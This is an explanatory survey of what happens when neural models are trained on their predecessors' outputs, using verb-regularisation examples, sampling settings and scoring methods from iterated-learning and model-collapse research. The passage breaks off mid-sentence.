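# Neural models trained on their predecessors' outputs: what drifts, what becomes regular and which rare patterns survive

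## What happens when each model learns from the one before it

A neural network can learn from another network's output, and its own output can then train a third. Researchers set up such sequences to study how languages change and what happens to knowledge when one learner copies another. Similar sequences arise without planning, because developers gather training text from the internet, and older language models wrote some of that text. At each step, a few errors in learning or copying may get through, and nothing in the next model's training data marks them as errors.

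Cotterell, Kirov and colleagues (2018), in *On the Diachronic Stability of Irregularity in Inflectional Morphology*, illustrate the design of their simulations with a toy example, which they do not present as a finding. A first network learns from real English verb forms and correctly produces *ran* as the past tense of *run*. A second network learns from the first one's output but produces *runned*, on the pattern of *walked* and *jumped*. The third network's training data contains only *runned* as the past tense of *run*. By the standard of that data, *runned* is as correct as *walked*, so the better the network learns, the more faithfully it passes *runned* on.

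A *generation* is one model in the sequence together with the output it passes on, and a *chain* is the whole sequence. The *teacher* is the model whose output trains the next generation. In one *handover*, a teacher produces data and a new model learns from them. The *original data* are what the first generation learned from, here the list of real verb forms, and no model in the chain produced them. Publications number generations differently. Cotterell and colleagues call the verb list generation 0 and the first network generation 1. In *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024) number the first model 0, so their model 1 has already learned from another model's text.

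### One handover, step by step

A neural network uses a large set of adjustable numbers, called parameters, to turn an input into an output. During training, the network is shown examples, and its parameters are adjusted a little each time to make the right output more probable. For a network that inflects verbs, the input is a base form with a label such as "past tense", and the output is a string of letters. For a language model, the input is a stretch of text, and the task is to predict the next token, which is a word or a piece of one (Jurafsky and Martin, *Speech and Language Processing*, 2026).

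The network computes a probability distribution, which gives every possible output a number, with all the numbers adding up to 1. In the textbook's example, a model given "So long and thanks for" assigns 0.44 to *all*, 0.33 to *the*, 0.15 to *your* and 0.08 to *that*. Sampling means picking one word at random according to these probabilities, so *that* comes up about eight times in a hundred. The chosen word goes at the end of the text, the model computes a new distribution, and the process repeats.

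Temperature is a setting that sharpens or flattens the distribution before sampling. Sampling at temperature T raises each probability to the power 1/T, then rescales the results to add up to 1. At T = 0.5, the probabilities of the four words above become about 0.58, 0.33, 0.07 and 0.02; at T = 2, they become about 0.35, 0.30, 0.20 and 0.15. A temperature above 1 therefore "moves probability to rare tokens" (Wiegmann, Hagen and colleagues, 2024, *Text Generation*), and a temperature below 1 takes probability away from them. The same trained model can thus produce the word *that* in its successor's training data about once in fifty draws or once in seven, depending on the temperature, which is independent of what the model learned.

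Two further quantities describe how well a model's distribution fits a given text. The log-probability of an output is the logarithm of the probability the model assigns to it. It is 0 when that probability is 1 and falls further below 0 as the output becomes less probable. The log-probability of a sequence is the sum of its tokens' log-probabilities. Perplexity is easier to read, and is the average log-probability per token with its sign reversed and the logarithm undone. A model that spreads its probability evenly over 20 words at every step has a perplexity of 20. If the model in the example gives *all* a probability of 0.44 and then *the* a probability of 0.77, its perplexity on that pair of words is about 1.7. When the text is human writing, lower perplexity is better because it means the model assigns that writing a higher probability.

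*Runned* can enter the chain in two ways. The second network may have trained badly and given *runned* a probability of 0.8, in which case sampling passes the mistake on. Or it may have trained fairly well, giving *ran* 0.9 and *runned* 0.1, and the draw produced the less probable form. Cotterell and colleagues interpret such a distribution as a population in which nine out of ten speakers say *ran*, but their procedure puts only one random draw per verb form into the list for the next generation. If the draw is *runned*, the next network is trained only on *runned* as the past tense of *run*, and its training data contain no record that *ran* had a probability of 0.9.

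Shumailov and colleagues divide the sources of error more finely. Statistical approximation error comes from the limited size of the sample and would vanish with an infinite sample. Functional expressivity error arises when the chosen kind of model cannot represent the data, as when a researcher fits a single bell curve to data with two peaks. Functional approximation error comes from the learning procedure and would remain even with unlimited data and a model flexible enough to represent them. Any of the three can reduce or increase the effect of another. For example, a more flexible model may offset the noise in a sample or learn it.

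Many chains are less pure than the one in the verb example, since a new generation can also receive data that no model produced. *Fresh data* are data from the original source that enter at a later generation. Le (2026), in *Who Pays for the Knowledge Models Copy?*, describes each generation's training text by a single number, the fraction f of fresh data; the remaining fraction, 1 − f, is a sample from the previous generation. Shumailov and colleagues allow one more ingredient and write the distribution of the next dataset as

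p(next) = α · p(model) + β · p(previous) + γ · p(original)

where p(previous) is the distribution behind the data that the current model learned from and p(model) is that model's approximation of it. The three weights are never negative and add up to 1. Setting α to 1 gives the chain of the verb example, in which everything that a generation knows of the original data has come through its teacher.

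### Rare patterns, and what can become of them

A rare pattern is a word, form, construction, fact or cluster of examples that makes up a small share of the data. Linguists measure how common something is in two ways. Token frequency is how often an individual item occurs, and type frequency is how many different items follow the same pattern. (In language modelling, "token" has a related meaning, a unit of text.) The two measures canLead to different answers, as they do for Old English verbs. About three quarters of these verbs were originally "weak", forming the past tense with a suffix, as *walk* does, while "strong" verbs changed their vowel, as *sing* does. But Hare and Elman (1993) note in *From Weared to Wore* that weak verbs tended to be uncommon words, while individual strong verbs tended to be very common. The suffix therefore had the higher type frequency and the strong verbs had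 the higher token frequency, so which of the two was rare depends on the measure.

When one model learns from another's output, a rare pattern may survive, be replaced by a regular form, or disappear. *Ran* survives if the next generation still produces it, and is replaced if that generation produces *runned* instead. The verb then still has a past tense, but the exception is lost. When a pattern disappears, nothing in particular takes its place. If a generation's text happens not to contain the word *itinerant*, a model that learns from that text alone has no evidence that the word exists, and no wrong form appears to reveal the loss.

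The way a researcher builds a chain partly determines which kinds of loss it can show. Cotterell and colleagues have each network produce a form for every entry in the verb list, including entries it never saw in training, so no verb can drop out and every loss appears as a wrong or regular form. A chain that passes on free-running text can lose a verb altogether. When a researcher tests facts with questions, the losses are more like those in the verb list, because a model that can no longer give the right answer will often give another one. Le therefore counts separately how often a model gives the right answer and how often it gives one that used to be true.

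A minority pattern also sometimes replaces the majority one. *Wear* once had a regular past tense but took on *wore* by analogy with *bear* and *tear*, and *dive* acquired *dove* on the model of *drive*. An account of chains that predicted only regular forms would be wrong about the history of these verbs.

### Two meanings of regularisation

The step from *ran* to *runned* is an instance of regularisation. Linguists, unlike machine-learning researchers, use this word for a change in a language in which the dominant pattern takes over from exceptions or competing variants. *The cognitive roots of regularization in language* (Ferdinand, Kirby and Smith, 2017) says that regularisation occurs when a learner's output varies less than the data the learner observed, and measures it by the drop in entropy. Entropy is a measure of variety in bits, given by H = −Σ p log₂ p, where p is the share of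 each variant. It is 0 when one variant occurs every time, and it grows as more variants share the occurrences more evenly.

Their worked example uses an invented language with four determiners (words like *the* or *a*). In the training data, the determiners have shares of 30, 30, 20 and 20 percent, an entropy of 1.97 bits. If a learner then produces them with shares of 70, 10, 10 and 10 percent, the entropy falls to 1.36 bits. The learner has removed 0.61 bits, or 31 percent of the variation, although it still uses all four determiners.

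Variation can also shrink while each word's overall share stays the same. Suppose 60 percent of nouns belong to one class and 40 percent to another, and four determiners have shares of 30, 30, 20 and 20 percent in both classes. If a learner begins to use the first two determiners only with the larger class and the other two only with the smaller, the overall shares remain the same, but each class now has two possible determiners instead of four. The entropy of the determiner given the noun's class falls from 1.97 bits to 1.00. The language has become more regular, but a count of surviving words would miss the change because no word has been lost.

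The entropy of *run* is zero throughout, because the verb had one past tense before the change and has one after it. The variety of past-tense patterns falls only across the verbs as a whole.

In machine learning, regularisation is something a researcher does to a model. *Regularization for Deep Learning* (2017) defines it as "any supplementary technique that aims at making the model generalize better", meaning perform better on examples outside the training data. One such technique, early stopping, ends training before the network has fitted every example. Another, dropout, randomly switches off some of the network's units during training.

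The two meanings of "regularisation" are connected in simulations of language change, because the training techniques help to cause the linguistic effect. A network with enough capacity and training could memorise the whole verb list and pass it on intact, leaving no change to study. Cotterell and colleagues therefore stop training early and apply dropout, reasoning that networks tend to learn simple patterns before exceptions. This creates the kind of pressure towards general rules that they see behind the change in *bake*, whose past tense was *boc* in Old English and is now *baked*. The amount of regularisation in such a chain thus partly reflects when the researcher chose to stop training. Referring to the techniques by plain names (early stopping, dropout and similar restraints on training) reserves "regularisation" for the change in the language.

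### Three lines of research

The oldest work on chains of neural networks grew out of a dispute among psychologists around 1990 over whether English speakers need two mechanisms for the past tense, a rule for *walked* and an associative memory for *ran*, or whether one network could handle both. In *A Connectionist Account of English Inflectional Morphology*, Hare and Elman (1992) looked for evidence in the history of English, since an account of how speakers inflect verbs today should also fit how those verbs changed in the past. (Connectionist research uses neural networks as models of the mind.) They trained a series of networks, each on its predecessor's output, and compared the result with changes in Old English.

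Iterated learning took shape in the late 1990s, most notably in the work of the linguist Simon Kirby, but its basic method is much older. In 1932 the psychologist Frederic Bartlett described experiments in which one person reproduced a story or picture from memory and the next person studied the reproduction. Smith (2002), in *The cultural evolution of communication in a population of neural networks*, describes the general scheme, in which learners acquire an ability by observing others' behaviour and their own behaviour becomes the evidence for later learners. The learners may be people, computer programs or mathematical idealisations. Smith counts a 1995 article by Hare and Elman as an early attempt at iterated learning, but notes that they supplied the verb system their chain started from. Later researchers asked whether an orderly system could arise from transmission alone, and which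 property of the learners would produce it. Much of the later theory builds on a 2007 proof by Griffiths and Kalish that a chain of Bayesian learners converges on the bias the learners bring to it.

Research on model collapse began in 2023, when Shumailov and several co-authors asked what would happen to successive versions of a model such as GPT once earlier versions had written much of the text available for training. Their 2024 article, which includes experiments with a small language model, defines model collapse as a degenerative process in which generated data pollute the next generation's training set. It distinguishes an early stage, in which a model begins to lose information about the improbable "tails" of the original distribution, from a late stage, in which its output bears little resemblance to the original and often has much less variety. Other researchers use the term differently.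 In *Position: Model Collapse Does Not Mean What You Think*, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025) went through 28 publications by hand and found at least eight definitions, so researchers can agree on every measurement and still disagree about whether a chain of models has collapsed. Under one strict definition, any increase in error over training on real data alone counts as collapse. Under another, collapse is a departure from the usual relation between the amount of training data and performance.

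Some recent work applies the older theories to language models. Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026), in *Model Collapse as Cultural Evolution*, treat a language model's built-in tendencies as the counterpart of the bias in iterated learning, and ask which linguistic structures degrade and in what order. They start every generation from the same base model, so that only data pass from one generation to the next. Le instead draws on population genetics, comparing a chain that samples its own training data to a small, isolated population, which loses rare variants by chance. In this comparison, fresh data act like migrants who bring the lost variants back.

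## How to set up a chain of models, and what each choice changes

Chains of models differ in size and purpose, but they follow the same loop:

1. Train the first model on the original data.
2. Have the model produce output. The researcher decides what input to give it (a verb and a tense, the opening of a passage, or only a marker for the start of a text) and how to pick one output from the model's probabilities.
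3. Build the next training set from this output, either alone or together with fresh data or data from earlier generations.
4. Train a new model on that set. It can *restart*, which means beginning from the same initial weights (another name for parameters) as every other generation, or *inherit* its teacher's weights.
5. Test the new model, make it the teacher and return to step 2.

Cotterell and colleagues report three generations of this loop, Guo and colleagues report ten, and Le reports six to twelve. The choices made in steps 2 to 4 help determine which rare patterns survive.

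### A chain of five verbs

An invented language has five verbs, whose past tenses are *went*, *saw*, *walked*, *wept* and *wrung*. Among the past-tense verbs in running text, *go* accounts for 40 percent, *see* for 25, *walk* for 20, *weep* for 10 and *wring* for 5. The first model learns all five past tenses. Each later model sees only six past-tense forms, drawn at random from the previous model's output in those proportions. It remembers each form it sees and adds *-ed* to any verb it has not seen.

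| Model | Forms it saw | Its past tenses, if it must produce all five verbs | Its past tenses, if it produces only verbs it saw |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | the full list | went, saw, walked, wept, wrung | went, saw, walked, wept, wrung |
| 2 | went, went, saw, walked, went, wept | went, saw, walked, wept, *wringed* | went, saw, walked, wept |
| 3 | went, saw, walked, went, saw, went | went, saw, walked, *weeped*, *wringed* | went, saw, walked |
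| 4 | saw, went, walked, went, went, saw | went, saw, walked, *weeped*, *wringed* | went, saw, walked |

In the first handover, *wrung* is not among the six forms drawn, so model 2 produces *wringed*. Six draws miss a verb with a 5 percent share about 74 percent of the time. In the second handover, *wept* is not drawn, so model 3 produces *weeped*. The third handover changes nothing, and drawing *wringed* would have made no difference, because the teacher no longer had any other past tense for *wring*.

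The last column uses the same draws, but each model now produces only the verbs it has seen, as happens when a chain passes on free-running text. This chain ends with three verbs instead of five, all with their original past tenses. The other chain keeps all five verbs but not all of their original past tenses, so a researcher would have to check both the number of verbs and their forms to find the damage in both chains.

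A researcher could also leave a verb's entry in the list unchanged whenever the verb is missing from the learner's training data. *Wrung* would then survive all three handovers because it was too rare to appear in any learner's training data. Cotterell and colleagues avoid this artificial protection by having each network produce every form in the list anew.

When every model must produce all five verbs, each verb's share stays fixed. Shares also stay fixed in Cotterell and colleagues' simulations, which take the frequencies of verb forms from outside the chain. When models produce only the verbs in their training data, a lost verb's share falls to zero, but in this example the remaining verbs keep their original proportions to one another. In a real chain of free text, those proportions change too, because each model learns them from its teacher's output. If *wring* happens to fall from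 5 percent to 3 percent in one generation's output, the next generation learns from text in which it is rarer and is more likely to lose it.

### Why a powerful network may change nothing

A network that has memorised the whole verb list gives each form in it a probability of 1. Sampling can then produce only those forms, so the chain can run for any number of generations without changing them.

To prevent this, Cotterell and colleagues stopped training after 100 passes through the data and used 30 percent dropout. A network whose training stops early may still give *runned* some probability, and random sampling can then produce it.

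A bottleneck causes losses by keeping some forms out of a learner's training data, so even the learners in the five-verb example, which have perfect memories, lose those forms. Early stopping can make a learner fail to learn a form it has seen many times. If an experiment uses both and varies neither, its results will not show which one caused a loss.

A model that learns perfectly preserves a list of verbs better than it preserves free text. Even if it matches the word frequencies of its training text exactly, it can only produce a text of limited length, so some rare words will be missing by chance.

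### How much the learner sees

The size of the bottleneck, or how much data each learner sees, was a central question in early simulations of iterated learning by Kirby, Brighton and others. Dowman, Kirby and Griffiths summarize the results in *Innateness and Culture in the Evolution of Language*. Regular languages emerge when learners see an intermediate amount of data. With too little, no stable language emerges, and with too much, the language is irregular, with an ad hoc expression for each meaning.

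In *Iterated Learning*, Smith, Kirby and Brighton explain the role of the bottleneck by comparing two extreme kinds of language. In a holistic language, every meaning has an arbitrary signal, so a learner must observe each pairing to know it. In a compositional language, parts of the signal stand for parts of the meaning, so a learner who has heard the words for "red" and "box" in any combination can name a red box. When learners cannot work out the signal for a meaning they have to express, they may say nothing or invent one, and either way the old pairing disappears.

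A simplified version of their calculation shows both ends of the range. Suppose there are 100 meanings, each pairing one of ten colours with one of ten shapes, and the learner hears examples chosen at random.

| Examples heard | Chance of knowing a given name in the holistic language | Chance of knowing it in the compositional language |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5% | 17% |
| 50 | 39% | 99% |
| 1,000 | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |

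With five examples, even the regular system breaks down each time one model trains the next. With 50, the regular system is passed on almost intact, but more than half of the arbitrary names are lost. With 1,000, the arbitrary names survive too, so the language is under no pressure to become regular. The number of examples matters for irregular verbs in the same way, because a learner can work out *walked* from other verbs but needs to see *wrung* itself.

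Dowman and colleagues also measured the effect in a mathematical model in which a language assigns each of four meanings to one of four classes. A fully regular language puts all the meanings in the same class. The learners began with only a weak preference for regularity, giving the four fully regular languages a combined probability of about 2 percent. But in the long run, a chain used one of those four languages 58 percent of the time when each learner saw ten examples, 70 percent with six and 84 percent with three. This result depends on learners always adopting the language they consider most probable. If they instead choose a language at random, in proportion to its probability, the number of examples doesn't affect the long-run outcome.

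*An iterated learning model of language change* (Bunyan, Bullock and Houghton, 2024) represents meanings and signals as strings of n zeros and ones. Each learner has one network that turns meanings into signals and another that turns signals into meanings. Both networks are trained on the teacher's examples. They are also trained together as an autoencoder, a network that learns to reproduce its own input. The first network turns a meaning into a signal, and the second tries to recover the meaning from that signal. An earlier neural version had only the network from signals to meanings, so the reverse direction had to be worked out by comparing every meaning with every signal, which already takes 65,536 comparisons when n is 8.

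Bunyan and colleagues report that a language fails to settle when the bottleneck is too small and may remain arbitrary when it is too large. The best size grows linearly with n, the number of digits in each meaning, while the number of possible meanings doubles with each added digit. A larger language therefore needs more examples but a smaller share of all possible meanings. A researcher who scales up a chain but keeps the bottleneck at, for example, 10 percent of all meanings may unintentionally remove the pressure towards regularity.

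A chain with a bottleneck can still produce a language of little use, with nearly the same utterance for every meaning. *Compositionality Through Language Transmission, using Artificial Neural Networks* (Perkins, 2021) reports this result after replacing the hand-written grammar rules in Kirby's earlier simulation with neural networks. Each student learned from its teacher until it reached 98 percent accuracy, yet the languages scored 0.024 on a scale from 0 (all utterances identical) to 1 (all different). Removing duplicate utterances before each handover, which had worked in an experiment with people, raised the score to 0.05 at most.

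Perkins attributes this to small learning errors that smooth out the differences between utterances in each generation. The remedy was to give each student a second network and train the pair to recover a meaning from the student's own utterance, which is impossible if two meanings share a name. The languages then became somewhat more compositional over the generations, though far less clearly than in Kirby's original simulation. A chain can make a language easier to learn by removing the distinctions it expresses, common and rare alike, unless some part of the training rewards keeping them.

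### How to pick the output

The forms a model passes on depend on both its probabilities and how its outputs are chosen. Cotterell and colleagues draw one form at random for each verb, whereas Perkins's networks always produce the most likely symbol. Suppose a network gives the correct irregular form a probability of 0.9 for each of 100 verbs. Random draws from these probabilities will replace about ten of the irregular forms, while always choosing the most likely form will keep all 100. If the network instead gives the irregular form a probability of 0.4 and the regular form 0.6, random draws will keep about 40 irregular forms, and choosing the most likely form will keep none.

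Taking the most likely output therefore preserves an exception that the network has learned well but removes one that it has only partly learned. The method is riskier for free text, where many words could fill each position, because a rare word may be plausible in hundreds of places without being the most likely choice in any of them.

Adjusting the temperature gives settings between these two methods. Guo and colleagues tested a language model on 200 verbs, half of them irregular, and measured the share of regular forms it produced. From a starting value of 0.62, the share rose over ten generations to 0.81 at a temperature of 1, to 0.87 at 0.8 and to 0.92 at 0.5. They also measured the variety of sentence constructions in the generated text, as entropy over 50 types. By the tenth generation it was 3.52 bits at a temperature of 1, 3.14 at 0.8 and 2.61 at 0.5. In this experiment, lower temperatures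 sped up regularisation and the loss of variety, but both also occurred at a temperature of 1.

Other settings can remove rare words even at a temperature of 1. Nucleus sampling keeps only the most likely words, adding them in order until their probabilities reach a threshold, and discards the rest before drawing. If a model gives four words probabilities of 0.44, 0.33, 0.15 and 0.08, a threshold of 0.9 discards the fourth word, because the first three already add up to 0.92. Guo and colleagues use nucleus sampling by default, with a threshold of 0.95. Le samples from the language model at a temperature of 1 with no such cut-off, so unlikely words can still be drawn.

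Guo and colleagues treat a low temperature as a tighter bottleneck, and in their experiments both made one of their measures peak earlier. This measure, how consistently similar meanings receive similar sentence structures, rose at first and then fell. It peaked in the third generation when each model passed on 50,000 passages, and in the first or second when it passed on 5,000. Lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.5 moved the peak from the fourth generation to the second.

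The two settings still lose rare words for different reasons. A small sample misses rare words by chance, and a larger one will contain more of them. A low temperature makes each rare word less frequent than the model's own probabilities would, and generating more text does not correct this.

### What else reaches the next model

In the simplest design, each generation's output replaces all the earlier data. Once a rare word disappears from the data, the next model can recover it only by chance or from knowledge it already had.

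A researcher can instead mix fresh data into every training set. Le draws a new sample of sentences at each generation from the pool that supplied the original data. The sample may repeat sentences the first model saw, but it may also contain rare words that model never saw.

The third design accumulates data, so each model learns from the original data and all the output since. If every generation adds as much text as there was at the start, the original data make up half of the training set after one handover and a tenth after nine. All the original words stay in the training set, but a model may learn them less well as their share shrinks. Later models also train on more data than those in a chain that replaces its data, which makes the two designs harder to compare directly. Le found that both mixing and accumulating limit the loss of rare words.

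A model can also get knowledge from its starting weights, as well as from its training data. A network that starts from random weights learns only from its training set. Many language-model chains, including Guo and colleagues', instead start each generation from a pretrained model, which has already learned from a large amount of human text. That text probably contained *wrung* many times, so the model may produce the word even if its teacher never did.

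Le built one experiment around 2,000 fictional people with invented names, so that the pretrained model could not already know where they lived. A model that inherits from its predecessor can also retain a fact that is missing from its latest training set, although further training may overwrite it. In Le's experiments, neither restarting nor inheriting was better for every kind of knowledge.

### Controls

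A chain can turn out differently each time it is run. In the five-verb example, *wrung* would have survived the first handover in about a quarter of runs. Researchers therefore repeat the whole chain with different random seeds, the numbers that determine its random choices. Guo and colleagues ran each condition with five seeds, and Le used three to five.

The generations of a single chain cannot replace these repetitions, because each generation inherits chance differences from the one before. Le therefore counts a whole chain as one observation, which limits what a few seeds can show. Suppose all three chains in one condition keep more rare words than all three in another. Only two of the 20 ways to rank two groups of three separate the groups completely, so a two-sided rank test cannot give a p-value below 0.1. With five chains in each condition, the lowest possible p-value is about 0.008.

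A chain also needs a parallel line of models that learn only from original-source data, with the same amount of data and training at every generation. Without it, a researcher may blame copying for errors that come from the model's own limits. In Le's experiment with fictional people, models trained only on original-source data gave the right city for about 55 percent of the people, since many names appeared about once in each training set. Losses from copying have to be measured from that level, not from 100 percent. The parallel line should also restart or inherit in the same way as the chain, because an inheriting model benefits from earlier rounds of training.

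Prompts may bring human-written text back into a chain that is supposed to contain none. Guo and colleagues have each model continue 50-token prompts. If prompts of that length came from human writing and stayed in the training set, they would make up a quarter of a 200-token passage. Cutting them out afterwards would not entirely remove their influence, because a prompt about an itinerant preacher makes the word *itinerant* more likely in the text that follows. Le avoids the problem by giving the language model only the start-of-text marker. If an experiment needs human-written prompts, the researcher can check how many of the rare words that seem to survive also occur in the prompts.

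## How to score a generation against the original data and against its teacher

A researcher can compare each generation with the original data to measure how much of the source has survived, or with its teacher's output to measure how well it copied. In the five-verb language, the fourth model copies all five of its teacher's forms correctly, but two of them, *weeped* and *wringed*, are wrong according to the original list.

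Suppose the list has N items, each a verb with a tense. Write f₀(x) for the original form of item x, and fₜ(x) for the form that generation t passes on. The two scores are

O(t) = (number of items with fₜ(x) = f₀(x)) / N

T(t) = (number of items with fₜ(x) = fₜ₋₁(x)) / N

O(t) is the score against the original and T(t) is the score against the teacher. The first generation learns from the original data, so O(1) and T(1) must be equal. The chain of five verbs gives these values:

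| Model | Past tenses it passes on | Score against the teacher | Score against the original |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | went, saw, walked, wept, wrung | 100% | 100% |
| 2 | went, saw, walked, wept, *wringed* | 80% | 80% |
| 3 | went, saw, walked, *weeped*, *wringed* | 80% | 60% |
| 4 | went, saw, walked, *weeped*, *wringed* | 100% | 60% |

N has to remain the length of the original list. When models produce only the verbs they have seen, the fourth model has no past tense for *weep* or *wring*. A researcher who leaves them out will report three correct forms out of three, or 100 percent. Counting "no form" as one more possible answer gives three out of five, or 60 percent.

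### The bound that links the two scores

Suppose an item's form in generation t differs from the original. Somewhere in the sequence f₀(x), f₁(x), …, fₜ(x), two neighbouring forms must differ, because otherwise the last form would equal the first. The item therefore changed in at least one handover. Adding up the shares of items that changed in each handover counts every such item at least once, so

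1 − O(t) ≤ [1 − T(1)] + [1 − T(2)] + … + [1 − T(t)]

For the fourth model in the table, 40 percent of the forms differ from the original, and the changes from each generation to the next also add up to 0 + 20 + 20 + 0 = 40 percent. The two figures are equal because no form changed twice. If a verb switches from *dived* to *dove* and back, it adds two changes to the sum but ends up matching the original. A low score against the teacher therefore does not prove that a chain has moved far from its source.

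A generation can score high against its teacher even when the chain has drifted far from the original data. If every handover changes 1 percent of the items, the score against the teacher is always 99 percent, but up to half the items can differ from the original after fifty handovers. If the changes are random and no changed item returns to its original form, about 39 percent will differ. A chain can also lose many items in one bad handover and then copy perfectly, so that every later generation scores 100 percent against its teacher without recovering what was lost.

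The bound holds only if the researcher scores the same forms that the model passes on. For example, a network's most likely form may be *ran*, but a random draw may pass *runned* to the next network. A researcher who scores only the most likely forms can then find that both networks match their training data perfectly, even though *ran* has been lost.

Pictures and free text have no fixed list of items to check, so researchers compare whole distributions. Vats, Crandall and Goree (2026), in *A Markovian View of Iterative-Feedback Loops in Image Generative Models*, measure "local drift" from the previous generation and "cumulative drift" from the original images. They measure both with the Fréchet Inception Distance, which compares the means and covariances of image features that a separate network extracts. When each image generator learned from its predecessor's labelled images, local drift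 fell quickly and then levelled off, while cumulative drift rose and then levelled off. A chain without labels was still drifting on both measures after 100 generations.

The formula for this distance gives a squared quantity, so the bound applies to its square root. For example, three sets of images with the same spread and with means at 0, 1 and 2 along a line have two local drifts of 1 each but a cumulative drift of 4, so adding the local drifts would underestimate how far the chain has moved.

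### English verbs over three generations

In 2018, Cotterell and colleagues built their chains from long short-term memory (LSTM) networks, which read and write a word one symbol at a time and were then the leading design for inflecting words. They started with 4,039 English past-tense forms and added each verb's other forms where a database listed them. They trained every network for 100 epochs (passes through the data) with a dropout of 0.3 and ran each chain for three generations.

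The experiment varied how often each form appeared in training. In the first condition, the frequencies came from Google's counts of words in real text, where many irregular verbs are very common. In the second, all forms were equally frequent. The third tested whether a verb benefits from the frequency of its relatives, as *underwent* might from *went*. The researchers picked a random 20 percent of the verbs and a random 40 percent of the inflections, such as the past tense, and kept the real frequencies of forms that fell in both selections. They scrambled all the other frequencies and scored only the forms whose real frequencies they had kept.

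| Frequencies | Score (%) | Generation 1 | Generation 2 | Generation 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real | Against the teacher | 99.72 | 99.92 | 100.0 |
| Real | Against the original | 99.65 | 99.63 | 99.63 |
| Real | Against the original, irregular forms | 96.91 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| Uniform | Against the teacher | 96.43 | 99.72 | 99.76 |
| Uniform | Against the original | 96.43 | 96.19 | 96.06 |
| Uniform | Against the original, irregular forms | 39.18 | 37.11 | 34.02 |
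| Scrambled | Against the teacher | 97.77 | 99.15 | 99.43 |
| Scrambled | Against the original | 97.77 | 97.56 | 97.56 |
| Scrambled | Against the original, irregular forms | 95.32 | 94.32 | 93.95 |

With uniform frequencies, the three handovers changed 3.57, 0.28 and 0.24 percent of the forms, a total of 4.09 percent. By generation 3, 3.94 percent of the forms differed from the original, slightly below the 4.09 percent bound. About nine tenths of the damage came in the first handover. The third network copied 99.76 percent of its teacher's forms, but by then the chain had lost almost two thirds of the original irregular forms.

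The scores do not show what replaced the lost forms, so a researcher also has to read the errors. Cotterell and colleagues' examples from the uniform condition include *buyed*, *thinked*, *breaked* and *seed* (for *saw*). These regular forms suggest that the networks were applying the general rule, not producing random strings.

In the results for real frequencies, the two scores at generation 1 should be equal, as they are in the other conditions, but the paper gives 99.72 and 99.65. Since 99.72 is also the score for regular forms, it may have ended up in the wrong column. The printed row also misses the bound by 0.01 percentage points, which rounding could explain. If both scores were 99.65, the row would satisfy the bound comfortably.

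The other anomaly is the rise in irregular forms from 96.91 to 100 percent. A lost form can return if a later network gives it some probability and a random draw picks it, but it would be surprising for every lost form to return in one handover. The caption of the paper's bar chart still contains a drafting note that "some results look fishy". It refers to the scrambled condition, where regular and irregular forms apparently both scored better than all forms together. This could happen because some forms on the list have neither label.

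A larger question is why uniform frequencies did so much damage. Kirov and Cotterell (2018), in *Recurrent Neural Networks in Linguistic Theory*, also made every verb equally frequent when they trained a very similar network for 100 epochs with the same dropout. Their network still gave the right past tense for 97.6 percent of the irregular verbs in its training data. Corkery, Matusevych and Goldwater (2019), in *Are we there yet?*, repeated the test on 4,039 verbs with ten random seeds and found an average of 96.90 percent (standard deviation 1.06).

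Equal frequencies alone therefore do not explain a score of 39.18 percent. Having to learn several forms of each verb is also an unlikely cause, because a version of Kirov and Cotterell's network that did so learned 99.2 percent of the irregular past tenses. The chain experiment also scored random draws, while the other two studies scored the output that a search ranked highest. None of the three papers tests which difference matters. In the chain experiment, real frequencies protected irregular forms, but the size of the effect may differ in other set-ups.

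### Support from related words

When the frequencies of other words were scrambled, the irregular forms that kept their real frequencies fell to 93.95 percent by generation 3, so a form's own frequency is not all that matters. Cotterell and colleagues conclude that irregular forms survive partly because related forms are common. Frequent training on *went* helps a network produce *underwent*, which needs the same change.

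They report p < 0.002 for the difference between the real and scrambled conditions, using a test that repeatedly swaps the two models' predictions at random. But they scrambled the frequencies only once. As they point out, the test shows only that this particular scrambling did worse than the real frequencies, and it would take thousands of scramblings to show that the real frequencies are unusually good.

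The size of the effect is also uncertain. The gap between the two conditions is only 1.6 percentage points at generation 1. It is 6 points at generation 3, but that figure depends on the suspicious real-frequency score of 100 percent. The design also cannot separate support from another verb's past tense, which may help *underwent*, from support from an identical participle, which may help the past tense *thought*.

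### What log-probability adds

Scoring by matching forms gives each verb either full credit or none. Suppose two networks both produce *wringed*, but one gives *wrung* a probability of 0.4 and the other gives it 0.0001. Neither gets credit, although their natural log-probabilities for *wrung* are −0.92 and −9.21. If each network is sampled again, the first will produce *wrung* two times in five and the second almost never. Log-probability can therefore show whether a lost form still has a realistic chance of returning. It can also show early that a form is weakening, as when the form still matches but its probability has fallen from 0.99 to 0.6.

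A researcher can score a generation against the original data by averaging log pₜ(f₀(x)), the log-probability that the model gives to the original form, over all items. Cotterell and colleagues call this average a Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is a standard measure of how far one distribution is from another. When the original data contain only one form for each item, that divergence is the log-probability with its sign reversed. The paper's values are negative, so they appear to be the log-probabilities themselves.

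With uniform frequencies, the log-probability of irregular forms fell from −424 in generation 1 to −4,288 in generation 2 and −4,504 in generation 3. The share of matching forms had mostly fallen by generation 1, and it dropped only about 2 percentage points more in generation 2. The log-probability fell much further in generation 2 probably because the first network had trained on forms such as *bought*, while the second had trained on replacements such as *buyed*. This removed much of the remaining chance of recovering the original forms.

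The paper gives no units for these values. They cannot be totals, because the value for irregular forms is more negative than the value for all forms together. If they were averages per form, they would imply implausibly small probabilities. The direction of change is therefore safer to use than the size. Even the direction is puzzling in the real-frequency condition, because the value for irregular forms fell from −11 to −107 in the same handover that supposedly brought every irregular form back.

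An average log-probability can also depend heavily on a few very bad cases. If a model gives nine original forms a probability of 0.9 and the tenth a probability of 10⁻²⁰, its average is −4.7. A model that gives all ten a probability of 0.05 has a better average, −3.0, although it will almost always produce the wrong form. Also reporting the median, or the share of forms below some probability threshold, would show the difference.

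Log-probability is especially useful for free text because it does not require a list of forms. Le measured how well language models predicted words in human-written abstracts that were newer than the models' pretraining data and that the models had not trained on. Le then compared the chain with a parallel line that learned only from fresh data. In a chain with 30 percent fresh data that restarted each generation, the average log-probability was 0.48 lower than in the parallel line for rare words and 0.21 lower for frequent words. The chain's models therefore typically gave a rare word about 62 percent of the probability that the parallel line gave it, and a frequent word about 81 percent.

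### Why rare patterns need their own score

An overall score is a weighted average. If wᵣ and wᵢ are the shares of regular and irregular forms in the list, then

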